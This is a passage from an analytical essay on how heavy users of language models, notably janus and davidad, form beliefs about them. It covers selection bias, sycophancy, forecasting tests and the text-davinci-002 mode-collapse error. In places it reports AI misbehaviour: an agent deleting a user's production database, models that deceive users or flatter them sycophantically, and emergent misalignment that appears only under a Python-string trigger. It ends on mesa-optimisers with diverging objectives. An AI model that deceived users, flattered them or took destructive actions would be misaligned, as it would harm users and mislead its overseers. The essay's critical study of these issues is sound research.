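A bolder argument compares prompting directly with a technical method. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, distinguish prompt engineering, the search for whatever prompt works best on a particular task, from prompt science, which uses prompts to discover and confirm regularities in what a model does. Within prompt science, exploratory prompting means trying new prompts to see what happens, and prompting studies vary the prompts systematically to test a hypothesis. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

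1. Researchers discovered many of the most important abilities of language models by prompting, including learning from examples in the prompt and reasoning step by step.
2. Nobody had known to look for these abilities.
3. Interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that researchers already held.
4. Prompting is therefore a central method for studying language models, and researchers are wrong to look down on it.

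Research on GPT-4 shows how exploration and systematic study can work together. Microsoft researchers explored an early version of the model and reported striking new abilities. McCoy and colleagues then tested how far such abilities went. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of three turns "lamp" into "odps". The model could decode such messages but had trouble encoding them, and it did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. Prompting revealed this pattern, but the explanation comes from the training data.

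The premise about interpretability is the weakest. Holtzman and Tan themselves mention researchers who took apart a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The researchers found that it used trigonometric identities to convert the addition into rotation around a circle. People hardly seem to have been waiting to confirm that hypothesis, and prompting the network would have shown only that its answers were right. One could reply that the word "largely" allows for exceptions, and that nobody has taken a large language model apart so completely.

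Failed prompts are also hard to interpret. Holtzman and Tan argue that difficulty describing a task to a model is a strong sign that the model doesn't represent the relevant concepts accurately, but it may also be a sign that the person isn't very good at prompting. People can treat their own failures as evidence about the model only if they are skilled enough at eliciting behaviour, and nobody has specified how much skill that requires.

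Even if every premise were true, the argument would support a conclusion only about prompting and interpretability, whereas the general claim compares practical familiarity to machine-learning knowledge as a whole. Some of the best prompts also came from people who had that knowledge. For example, OpenAI's researchers got GPT-2 to summarize text by adding "TL;DR", which people online often write before a summary. The instruction to think step by step works on the same principle. Researchers made these discoveries by prompting, but they got the ideas for the prompts by thinking about the text the models were trained on.

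### Better concepts from closer contact

The preface to janus's collected posts argues that people first described GPT with categories formed before GPT existed, and that these fitted badly. Many hours with GPT-3 gave janus information quickly and built intuitions, which led to categories that fitted better. The preface concludes that "relentless empiricism" is a great way to develop concepts.

Few people dispute that the old categories fitted badly, but the claim that hours of use lead to better concepts is much less secure. The evidence for it comes from one person, whom people remember because the concepts succeeded. The cases of Gwern and Chalmers suggest that long use doesn't guarantee such concepts and isn't always needed for them. According to the preface, post-training also undermined some of janus's frameworks, and janus had to start again for chatbots. Long contact with one kind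 of model evidently didn't produce concepts that would fit the next kind.

According to the preface, janus spent so much time with GPT-3 both as good scientific practice and for the pleasure of its strange prose. People who enjoy something that much may notice more in an hour than a researcher who does it out of duty. If so, having reluctant theorists prompt a base model for a month might achieve less than janus's example suggests.

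### Forecasts as a test

In the comments on Shlegeris's post, William_S proposed that investigators test their skill by making predictions. They could predict which tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, a model would manage, or bet on which of two tasks models would master first. They could also predict what percentage of a prompt's continuations would have some property, then generate many continuations and count how many do.

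The last test is the easiest to score. Say an investigator predicts that 30 per cent of the continuations of the keeper's log will mention a ship, and 82 out of 200 do. The observed rate is 41 per cent, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41\times 0.59}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

so the forecast is off by about three times the standard error, too much to blame on sampling. A person who has read the literature but never used the model could forecast the same prompts. Over a hundred prompts, the difference between their average errors would measure what use had taught the investigator beyond the published results.

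Shlegeris thought such tests reasonable but perhaps too hard and too high-level. He was interested in simpler questions, such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name from 100 tokens back than from 50. Test designers face a tradeoff, because simple questions have clear answers but are further from what a theorist would want to know.

Carlini (2023) built a public game of this kind, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. Players see a question and state how likely GPT-4 is to answer it correctly. Their score is the log-loss, the penalty also used in predictive training, so a player who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.69. On Carlini's results page, the average player did worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions, all except the capital of France and integration by parts. The average loss over all 28 was 1.40, about twice the loss from always answering 50 per cent.

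The players may still have known something about GPT-4, because log-loss punishes overconfidence severely. A player who gives the true outcome a probability of 0.001 incurs a loss of 6.9. If one player in five did this and the rest were almost certain of the right answer, the average loss would still be about 1.4. The game therefore measures caution as well as knowledge of GPT-4, and its averages don't separate heavy users from people who had barely tried the model.

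Short acquaintance can make forecasts worse. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements. They then used these to estimate how well a model would do on the questions people would choose to give it:

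$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of question $x$ among those that people give to model $f$, and $t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and people use it only for arithmetic, so it scores 1. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People who see it solve a hard problem trust it equally with all three subjects, so it scores 0.67, although it can do everything the first model can. Vafa and colleagues found that when the stakes were high, this kind of overconfidence lowered the largest models' scores. Long use might correct the overconfidence, but the study didn't test this because participants saw only one answer at a time.

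Reading the literature doesn't seem to guarantee good forecasts either. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers in natural language processing judged which of two ideas in their own area would work better. The majority vote of five was right for 48.9 per cent of 45 pairs, while a system built on a language model reached 64.4 per cent. With so few pairs, coin tosses would usually score between 35 and 65 per cent, so the researchers may have had some ability that the test was too small to detect. Forecasting which research idea will work better is also a different task from forecasting what a model will write.

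No study seems to have compared how well long-term users of a model and people who have only studied it can forecast its behaviour. Such a study should also include a model that neither group has used, because familiarity with one model may not help with another. One of the five frequent users in the study of AI-written text caught at least 86.7 per cent of AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7 per cent of those by o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The other four did about as well as before. Shlegeris suspected that some knowledge of one model would carry over to others, because models of similar predictive ability probably learn similar features of English, but said that he generally had no idea.

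### From forecasts to concepts

A second copy of a model, given the same prompt, can predict the model's next-token probabilities perfectly, but nobody would say that the copy has a good concept of what language models are. Trott compares explanations to maps. A map that reproduced its territory atom by atom would be useless, and an explanation likewise has to leave out most of the detail and still apply to new cases.

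People who forecast a model's output equally well can also disagree about which concepts describe the model. Gwern and janus would probably have made much the same predictions about GPT-3's next page, though they disagreed about whether there was an agent behind it. Someone might also find a useful concept and remain mediocre at guessing how many continuations will mention a ship. A test could therefore rank two investigators correctly by forecasting skill without showing which one would do better conceptual work.

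Forecasts could still help test a concept if the forecasters didn't come up with it themselves. Researchers could teach one group of newcomers the simulator vocabulary and another group only the facts about next-token prediction, then ask both to forecast how a base model would continue prompts that neither had seen. If the simulator vocabulary makes longer thoughts manageable, as one of its defenders said, the first group should do better on complicated prompts, such as a scene with several characters lying to one another, but no better on simple ones, such as a question about the capital of Australia.

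## How long interaction can mislead the investigator

Using a model for a long time teaches people what to expect from it, but it can also make them confident in false beliefs. In 2026, *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* noted that davidad, an AI safety researcher, had become far more hopeful about alignment, seemingly through thousands of hours of talking to language models. Vendrov thought something similar had happened to janus. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether the two had learned something about the models or whether the models had changed their judgement. Several ordinary errors are relevant to that dispute, and they can mislead a careful person even if the model is not deceptive.

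### Choosing what to keep

Suppose an investigator suspects that a base model's characters tend to notice they are fictional. The investigator writes a story with the model in twenty steps, generating eight continuations at each step and keeping one. A choice among eight equally likely continuations supplies three bits, so the whole story contains

$$20\times\log_2 8 = 60 \text{ bits}$$

of the investigator's own choice. It is one of $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, paths that the same procedure could have taken. Not all of those bits reflect personal taste. If six of the eight continuations were always so bad that anyone would reject them, the real choice would be between two, which leaves 20 bits. That is still one story in about a million.

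Now suppose that the trait appears in only 2 per cent of independent continuations. The chance that it appears at least once among the 160 is

$$1-0.98^{160}\approx 0.96$$

The investigator is therefore almost certain to see the trait, and will probably keep a continuation that shows it, because they were looking for it. If they keep one whenever it turns up, about three of the story's twenty passages will show the trait, compared with an average of 0.4 if they had always taken the first continuation. A reader who assumed the story was typical output would think the trait more than seven times as common as it is. The exaggeration would probably be worse in a real story, because one such remark in the prompt makes others more likely.

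The remedy is to keep the rejected continuations and count them too. The Loom stored whole trees, so its users could have done this easily. But this isn't enough to show how often the trait arises by itself, because the later continuations all follow text that the user selected. To find that out, someone has to run the original prompt a few hundred times without selecting or editing the results.

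Selection also affects people who only read the results. One commenter on Vendrov's post recalled that janus had selected or promoted a substantial share of all the model output they had ever seen, and resolved to stop reading janus. This is a drastic remedy because it discards janus's arguments along with the transcripts. Reporting how many rollouts each published one was chosen from would help more.

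*Dialogue*, a written debate between Gabriel Alfour and davidad, raises the possibility that long-term users are a skewed sample. Alfour, who has fine-tuned many models, suggests that people give up when they can't get output that makes sense to them. If so, those who have lasted a thousand hours are people for whom the models happened to work well, and their impressions may not hold for the people who left.

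### Generalising from one prompt

In early 2023, people posted screenshots of ChatGPT as proof that it was brilliant or stupid. In one, it praised the benefits of eating crushed glass. Trott thought such a screenshot could be informative but could rarely settle a hypothesis, partly because people seldom state the hypothesis clearly enough to know what would count against it.

A single run establishes little about how often a model will do something in response to a prompt. If the model does it on the first try, that rules out only rates below 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and if it fails, that rules out only rates above 95 per cent. A hundred failures in a row would rule out rates above about 3 per cent, but only for that prompt.

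Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, builds on janus's theory and restates the heavy users' point about failed prompts in terms of characters: saying that language models can't do something means only that nobody has found a character who can. One good rollout is enough to show that a model has an ability, but the next prompt might disprove a claim that the model lacks it.

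The same reasoning applies to a model's moral character. An investigator who has had long conversations with a wise and gentle Claude has shown that the network can write such a character, but not how often other users meet it or whether it is still there when Claude is fixing someone's code. More conversations of the same kind won't answer those questions. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat seemed almost entirely well behaved until the researchers asked for answers as a Python string.

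An investigator can guard against this error by writing down, before the first run, what behaviour would count as evidence for the claim and which situations the claim is meant to cover. Someone else should then choose prompts from across those situations. This is more tedious than following an interesting conversation, which may be why heavy users seldom report doing it.

### Reading motives into text

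In the spring of 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a user's production database. On 3 May, janus wrote that Claude had done it intentionally, or that its "subconscious" had, because it was "angry and hurt". But when the user asked the agent why, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment and hadn't checked.

Neither explanation deserves much trust. janus inferred a motive from a single act. The agent's confession is what an apologetic engineer would write, and a model asked to explain a mistake is likely to write something similar whatever happened inside the network.

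One could test janus's explanation by replaying the session several hundred times on a copy of the database, half with hostile instructions and half with the same instructions in neutral language. If the agent deleted the data equally often in both halves, there would be little reason to attribute the deletion to anger. If hostility made deletions more common, the agent might still just be working badly because abusive prompts resemble the messages that surround bad code. In that case it should also make more harmless mistakes, whereas a resentful agent should do the most damage where it would hurt this user.

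Milička, like Marks and colleagues, would describe the characters in human terms but not the model itself. On this view, "angry" might usefully describe the Assistant in one conversation without being true of the network. Even the characters can behave in ways that no person would, because they inherit the model's limits. They have trouble counting letters, and a human-like character may assume it has a long-term memory when it has none.

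Refusing to mention motives at all can also mislead. In his debate with Alfour, davidad says that people should doubt both whether a model's statements are true and whether they express anything the model believes. But he thinks that rigidly denying models any beliefs or preferences explains their writing poorly and hinders the search for a better explanation. This is a fair point. Experiments on the persona idea have used motives to predict something that a more mundane explanation did not, while janus's remark about the database has not yet led to such a prediction.

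### Models that adapt to the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It is a nuisance for someone who wants advice, but a more serious problem for someone studying the model, because it affects the evidence.

Suppose an investigator has a theory about language models and asks a model whether the theory is right. The table uses invented figures to compare a candid model with a sycophantic one. The calculation starts with even odds that the theory is right and treats the replies as independent.

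| Model | Agrees if the theory is true | Agrees if it is false | Odds after one agreement | Odds after twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | About $10^{12}$ to 1 |
| Sycophantic | 95% | 90% | 1.06 to 1 | About 3 to 1 |

An investigator who mistakes the second model for the first will feel certain when the evidence favors the conclusion by only three to one. The evidence is even weaker if the twenty agreements come from one conversation, because each one becomes part of the prompt for the next.

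The models that people most enjoy talking to may be the most misleading. Researchers found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic, and a user is unlikely to choose a cold model for a thousand hours of conversation.

Besides openly agreeing with the user, a model can also adopt the user's theory and start talking in its terms. Milička describes explaining simulator theory to the assistant based on Claude 3 Opus, which then happily chooses a new role for itself, usually one that isn't human. We would expect this if simulator theory were right, but also if the model plays along with whatever theory it has just heard, so it is at most weak evidence for simulator theory.

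Long interaction also changes the user. Alfour says that long contact with anything gives people new associations, new tastes, and a new sense of whose reactions matter. For example, someone who had to inspect thousands of portraits of Joe Biden would end up preferring some to others. davidad accepts this but argues that models adapt to their users far more, per token, than users adapt to models. He says he has deliberately increased his own adaptation to get more information out of the exchange. Alfour doubts that the two kinds of adaptation are comparable, and expects models to amplify whichever parts of a user's personality have the least contact with reality.

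An investigator can measure the effect by starting many fresh conversations, saying they believe the theory in half of them and its opposite in the rest. If the model endorses the theory in 95 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, most of its agreement depends on what the user appears to think. Better still, the investigator can leave the theory out of the prompts and have someone who doesn't know the theory read the answers.

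davidad's own method is to give the same text to different checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, or to one checkpoint under different system prompts. This is a real control, and it can show that two models differ. It doesn't remove what the user brings, because every checkpoint receives the same text, written by the same person. If later checkpoints are better at working out what that person admires, they will look wiser in the comparison whether or not they are.

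### Familiarity that expires

A heavy user's knowledge of a model may be accurate but out of date. Trott takes this worry seriously in the case of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers studied so closely that the work got its own name, "BERT-ology". By March 2023, BERT had about 60,000 citations, but newer models had overtaken it.

In programming, the pace has since become much faster. The weekly newsletter issue *AI #149* reports that Andrej Karpathy considers any view more than a month old deprecated. He was talking about coding tools, and a distinction like the one between simulator and simulacrum should last longer than a software tip. Still, a thousand hours at two hours a day takes 500 days, and the models may change in that time. The discussions of davidad and janus alone mention Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

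One commenter on Vendrov's post thought that prompting skill had lost most of its value because a base model needed a prompt that implied a brilliant programmer was writing, while a post-trained model does nearly as well with a plain request. Another replied that Opus 4.7 had made a different skill more valuable, which is treating the model in a way that gets good work from it. Both could be right, in which case years of practice matter less than they seem to, and recent practice matters somewhat more.

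davidad believes that the skill carries over. He told Alfour that people with more than a thousand hours of experience, such as himself and janus, can get "a pretty good sense of a new model in about 2h". If so, their predictions about an unfamiliar model should be better than a newcomer's after the same two hours.

An investigator can limit the damage by recording the model's name and the date with every observation and running a fixed set of prompts on each new release. Asking why a pattern exists also helps predict whether it will last. Milička expects that difficulties caused by the way current models divide text into tokens will disappear if developers adopt another method. Habits that models pick up from stories, such as expecting events to follow a familiar plot, should last, because nobody has a reason to remove stories from the training data.

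### The dispute over davidad and janus

davidad directs a programme on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Vendrov had thought of him as someone who understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone. In the debate with Alfour, davidad said that, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, "frontier LLMs have grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". To grok something is to understand it thoroughly, and a natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently. He thinks that the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. This, he says, makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

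He had held a similar view until 2012. AlphaGo then persuaded him that a machine could become dangerously good at strategy without any wisdom. His confidence in a natural concept of goodness "returned over the last year as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He added that this should make some people very suspicious, including his 2024 self.

His position is more qualified than its opening statement suggests. He agrees that models often deceive their users, and he wouldn't trust them with critical tasks. He compares them to a student who has grasped differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam. In the interview *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad), he says today's models are "in the right basin", meaning that if they kept reflecting and improving themselves, they would more likely than not become better. He therefore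 favours faster self-improvement, although he still regards a risk of 5 to 8 per cent as unacceptable.

The interview lists his sources of evidence as emergent misalignment, a turning point around mid-2024 in falling misalignment scores, and "non-transferable, non-data evidence from direct investigation". The two ran out of time before discussing any of them.

Other people can examine only some of the items on that list. davidad reads emergent misalignment as a sign that good behaviour should spread from narrow training as readily as bad behaviour does. The experiments give this some support, but they also show that a model can behave well in ordinary conversation and badly elsewhere. davidad told Alfour that existing benchmarks capture goodness "not well", so he can't treat a fall in benchmark scores as strong evidence either. The remaining item is the direct investigation, which by his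 own description he can't hand to anyone else.

Vendrov put the matter as a dilemma:

1. If davidad and janus are wrong, models have convinced a highly informed sceptic that they have a property he once thought extraordinarily hard to achieve. The field should then keep a reserve of safety researchers who don't talk to models.
2. If davidad is right, technical alignment is basically solved. What remains is to scale up the good models quickly, and alignment researchers can go home.

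The dilemma leaves out the most likely cases. As one reply pointed out, talking to models may provide some evidence that they will stay aligned, and davidad may be overconfident about how much. Another reply said davidad was claiming only a better starting point. Vendrov granted that conclusive evidence was unlikely, so people would have to keep working on the problem, and later warned readers not to treat the summary as a fair statement of davidad's view. Even if davidad is wrong, the models need not have fooled him on purpose, since selection and sycophancy could produce the same confidence.

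One commenter, who helped moderate LessWrong, suspected that talking to models too much had warped janus's judgement. The moderator recalled that an AI agent run by janus had tried to post a comment under the simulator essay, reporting experiments on how Claude behaves when it writes like a base model. The moderator rejected the comment, then approved it after janus vouched for it. janus said that receiving more comments like it would be a reason to write more on the site, but to the moderator it looked much like the twenty or so submissions about AI experiences that the site rejected every day.

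The anecdote is weak evidence. Another reader found the agent's comment interesting but wouldn't have trusted its results without checking them. The moderator also conceded that long use might not have changed janus's taste. There is no record of how janus would have judged such a comment in 2019.

One commenter offered a gentler explanation, that people grow fond of whatever they spend years on and start to overlook its faults. The commenter compared janus to economists who play down what is horrifying about capitalism, and added that such people usually understand their subject far better than others do. The commenter was more worried about staff at AI companies, who use stronger models than the public does and whose colleagues use the same ones all day. If those models distort judgement, a trusted colleague asked for a second opinion may make the same error.

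Several people doubted that any amount of conversation could support davidad's conclusion. One didn't see how anyone could get enough evidence that current models' good qualities would survive a change in how developers build AI. Another compared the conclusion to judging the hindbrain nicely aligned before the prefrontal cortex had evolved. This objection would hold even if davidad had judged every current model correctly.

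### Results that an outsider can check

One sceptic had heard for years that janus's circle could do amazing things with language models, and asked for results that "someone with less context can look at" and find impressive. The sceptic wanted to see programmers who got better code out of the models than anyone else, or artists who got better pictures, but had so far seen mainly models producing weird text.

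In reply, one defender suggested that the group was skilled at breaking models' rules, but couldn't give an example when challenged and conceded the point. Another said the group was good at explaining why models fail for particular people, often because those people are hostile to them. A third reader said janus had original ideas about language models that only long immersion could have produced. This reader judged an obsession by whether it improves or degrades someone's thinking.

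That is a sensible test, though it needs a judge who doesn't share the obsession. janus's early work passes it fairly well. Outsiders could check that GPT-3 solved more problems when led through them step by step, and they could argue about the simulator idea without having used a base model. But the sceptic was asking mostly about recent years, for which the defenders had less evidence.

The claim about hostile users would be a good one to test first. Researchers could give a few dozen people the same tasks and model, have half write politely and half rudely, and have the results scored by graders who see only the finished work. Either result would be useful even to people who have no opinion about janus.

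davidad's claim is harder to test, and he and Alfour disagree about what a test should look like. Alfour accepts impressions as evidence when they come from putting models in many realistic moral situations and classifying what they did. He gives little weight to the impressions of someone who has adapted to a system that predictably gives a certain range of answers, and compares this to spending 90 per cent of one's time on New Atheist forums. Beliefs, in his view, should stay within a step or two of something one can check. davidad agrees that checking is crucial, but he also counts it as support when many explanations fit together. Against a sycophantic model this is weak protection, because such a model can supply any number of explanations that fit.

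In his defence, davidad recalls that his prediction of a jump in AI capabilities in 2024 also began with "vibes" and that people could measure the jump later. Judging how much this example supports him would require a list of his other predictions based on vibes, including any that were wrong. He also wants better measurements, and his proposals include interpretability tools that could quantify such impressions and randomised trials that place different AI agents in the same human organisation.

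Vals asked why people should act on impressions before such measurements exist rather than pause, since a pause would lower the risk whether davidad is right or wrong. davidad answers that openly available models are already close to dangerous abilities, so the world needs better models to defend against them. This strategic argument only works if the better models are as good as he thinks.

davidad himself says that if he had cared most about keeping his own thinking sound, "I would have stayed away from LLMs". He also wants some people to refuse to use them, as a hedge. People in such a reserve couldn't investigate models directly, and reading other people's favourite transcripts would expose them to the same selection. They could, however, choose the test situations in advance and grade the complete set of unlabelled transcripts, without knowing which came from the models that davidad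 admires.

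## Which machine-learning knowledge conceptual work needs

The general claim sets practical familiarity against machine-learning knowledge, but the latter is really four things that people can learn separately.

- Facts about a model's training cover what its developers did: which data they used, which methods, and in what order. People need these facts to say what caused a behaviour.
- Published results are what other researchers have measured. janus missed one when claiming that a model could learn first-rate skill from random behaviour.
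- The mathematical theory of learning shows which behaviour a penalty or reward favours. The argument that predictive training rewards honest probabilities depends on it entirely.
- The skill of training and probing models lets people change one thing at a time. Without it, nobody would have discovered what training on insecure code does.

The best-documented mistake in the heavy users' work touches on all four, although a single fact would have prevented it.

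### What janus saw in text-davinci-002

In 2022, OpenAI's API offered both the original GPT-3 (davinci) and text-davinci-002, a newer model that followed instructions. janus compared them in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Conjecture posted on 8 November 2022. When prompted with "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 produced almost every time the answer that there is no one answer. It often assigned a single next token a probability above 99 per cent.

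janus first guessed that the model had learned a stock reply to controversial questions. Then janus tried to have it write a story in the clipped style of the forum 4chan, narrated by a lawyer whom a Google chatbot had hired. The lawyer kept walking out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI had presumably trained the model on few such stories, so a stock reply could hardly explain this. The random-number test came out much as it had with InstructGPT, except that the favourite was 97.

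The most informative test was to rewrite part of an answer and let the model continue from there. The continuation accounted for the change, then usually returned to nearly the same ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. janus called such endings attractors.

Some people suggested that the model was behaving as if someone had lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is. At temperature $T$, the loop draws a token with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the model's own probability for it. If post-training had only lowered the temperature, raising it again would restore the old variety. janus tried this and found that little changed at 1.4, while at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. To see how that can happen, suppose the model gives the most likely token 99 per cent, ten sensible alternatives 0.99 per cent between them,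 and 50,000 nonsensical tokens the remaining 0.01 per cent.

| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

Nonsense becomes more likely than the model's top choice before the sensible alternatives gain much probability. Post-training therefore changed more than the overall sharpness of the probabilities.

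Anyone with access to the API could have made these observations. Naming the behavior required some machine-learning knowledge, since janus took the term "mode collapse" from a common problem with GANs. Identifying the cause required more, and janus attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the original title.

### The correction

Eleven days later, janus announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus could not remember how the assumption had come to seem like a fact, and had talked to dozens of people over several months about odd behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting. In the post, janus thanks people at Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions, so janus had access to plenty of machine-learning expertise.

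In a side note to its announcement of the instruction-following models, OpenAI had said that the versions on the API used a "similar but slightly different" training method. Readers still disagreed in 2025 about whether this hint was enough. In *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, one said OpenAI had definitively lied. Another replied that it had not explicitly lied, but that anyone who didn't read its documentation very carefully could easily get the wrong idea.

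OpenAI later disclosed that the method, called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate answers written by people and model-written answers that raters had scored seven out of seven. Training on top-rated answers can narrow a model's output without any reinforcement learning. Suppose a model hedges in 30 per cent of its answers, and raters give top marks to 60 per cent of the hedged answers and 5 per cent of the blunt ones. Training on the top-rated answers multiplies the odds of hedging by twelve, so the share of hedged answers rises to 84 per cent. If the developers sample from the new model and repeat the process, the share rises to 98 per cent.

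janus had reasoned that such extreme confidence did not look like the product of predictive training, which rewards a model for being as uncertain as its data warrant. That is correct, but fine-tuning on selected answers uses data that are themselves narrow, and a model can match them honestly and still sound like a broken record. The theory was sound. janus had applied it to a training history that never took place.

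The observations still held after the correction, as did two examples from models that had actually been trained with RLHF. One was a summariser in an OpenAI paper that used the same template, with the same spelling mistakes, for every post. The other came from an anecdote by Paul Christiano about a model that OpenAI had accidentally overtrained to write cheerful text, which ended every story with a wedding party.

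janus's more theoretical suggestion, that text-davinci-002 behaved more like "a coherent goal-directed agent" than a simulator, lost much of its support. The attractors had made janus suspect that OpenAI had trained the model by rewarding outcomes. If a model has learned from the results of its own rollouts, there is reason to see a repeated ending as an outcome it steers towards. But if it only imitated highly rated text, the ending may just be common in that text. text-davinci-002 could still have inherited habits from RLHF, because Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", and some of those may have gone through RLHF.

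Neither a month with a reinforcement learning textbook nor another month with the Loom would have prevented this mistake. Someone had to tell janus what OpenAI had done. In this case, the general claim holds for theoretical knowledge but not for factual knowledge.

### A test that may have missed the effect

In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI really had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Over four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently less predictable than the other two. Even the lawyer's early exit turned out to be less special than it had seemed, because davinci had him leave in six of ten continuations. (The temperature for that test was 0.3, which reduces variety by itself, so davinci's ten continuations may understate what it would normally write.)

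One commenter rejected the test's result. After a few hours of writing Japanese verse with both models, the commenter had no usable poems from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 readily produced verse on varied topics. The commenter suspected that the test measured the wrong thing, because it measured how unpredictable a single token was, and a model can vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding. janus might have been right about the phenomenon even if the examples turned out to be poor ones.

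This is a good argument for practical familiarity, since a long-time user noticed something the graphs couldn't show. It isn't proof, and the same commenter's experience with GPT-4's poetry is a reason for caution. They first found the poetry easy to steer, later decided that this optimism was misplaced, and couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or the early samples had dazzled them.

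The March post also gave a theoretical reason to doubt that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of answer $a$, $r(a)$ is its reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Every answer that was possible before is still possible, so the paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

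In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), the same kind of penalty leads to the opposite verdict. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and 60 per cent of people prefer A. If the reward difference equals the logarithm of the odds of preference, as the usual model assumes, the odds of A become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

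With $\beta=1$, the model gives A 60 per cent of the time, like the population. But developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, and even at 0.1 the model gives A 98.3 per cent of the time. The two papers agree about the mathematics, but one uses "collapse" to mean that an answer becomes impossible and the other to mean that it becomes very rare. A user who gets the same poem every time cares about the second meaning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that the goal of maximising expected reward itself leads to collapse, even when several responses are valid.

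Working with the concept of mode collapse therefore requires some mathematics. Without it, one could easily assume that a penalty has its intended effect. But the formula describes the best possible policy for a given reward, and real training may stop well short of it.

### Comparing the stages of training

After the correction, one reader proposed training various models by different methods on known data, because too little was known about OpenAI's models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, came close to this without training anything. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. The Think line began post-training by imitating reasoning written by two other models, while the Instruct line learned from a broader mixture of sources. Both were then trained on pairs of better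 and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

For each prompt in fifteen tasks, the researchers sampled sixteen answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change in this variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Imitation | Answer pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
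|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitation caused most of the damage, particularly where the examples came from only two models. This fits what people eventually learned about text-davinci-002. RLHF could still cause such damage, because the reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct lines rewarded verifiable answers rather than answers human raters liked. The comparison between the two lines is also imperfect, because the Instruct line started from the Think line's first checkpoint.

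The results also partly support the commenter who had complained about the measure. On story prompts, the Think line's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

Karouzos and colleagues then refined the concept of mode collapse. A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and few people would object to that loss. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the lost variety had also disappeared among the correct answers. It was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent on one of the programming tests. The term "mode collapse" had covered both the removal of mistakes and the loss of variety among correct answers. Separating the two took a good idea, tasks with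 known answers and access to the models at each stage, but hardly any familiarity with how the models write.

A later reviewer of janus's post praised it as a rare kind of research, in which the questions came from watching language models rather than from a list prepared beforehand. That seems a fair account of what long use of the models contributed. Karouzos and colleagues had a well-defined question partly because others had already noticed that something was wrong.

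### A concept from before the chatbots

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) takes its early examples from reinforcement learning, image classifiers and biological evolution. The paper is dated June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

The paper starts from a distinction between being optimised and optimising. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, because a designer searched through possible objects and picked one that works, but the cap does no searching itself. An optimiser, in the paper's sense, searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters. If it finds a network that also searches, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser. The network's objective may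 differ from the one used in training.

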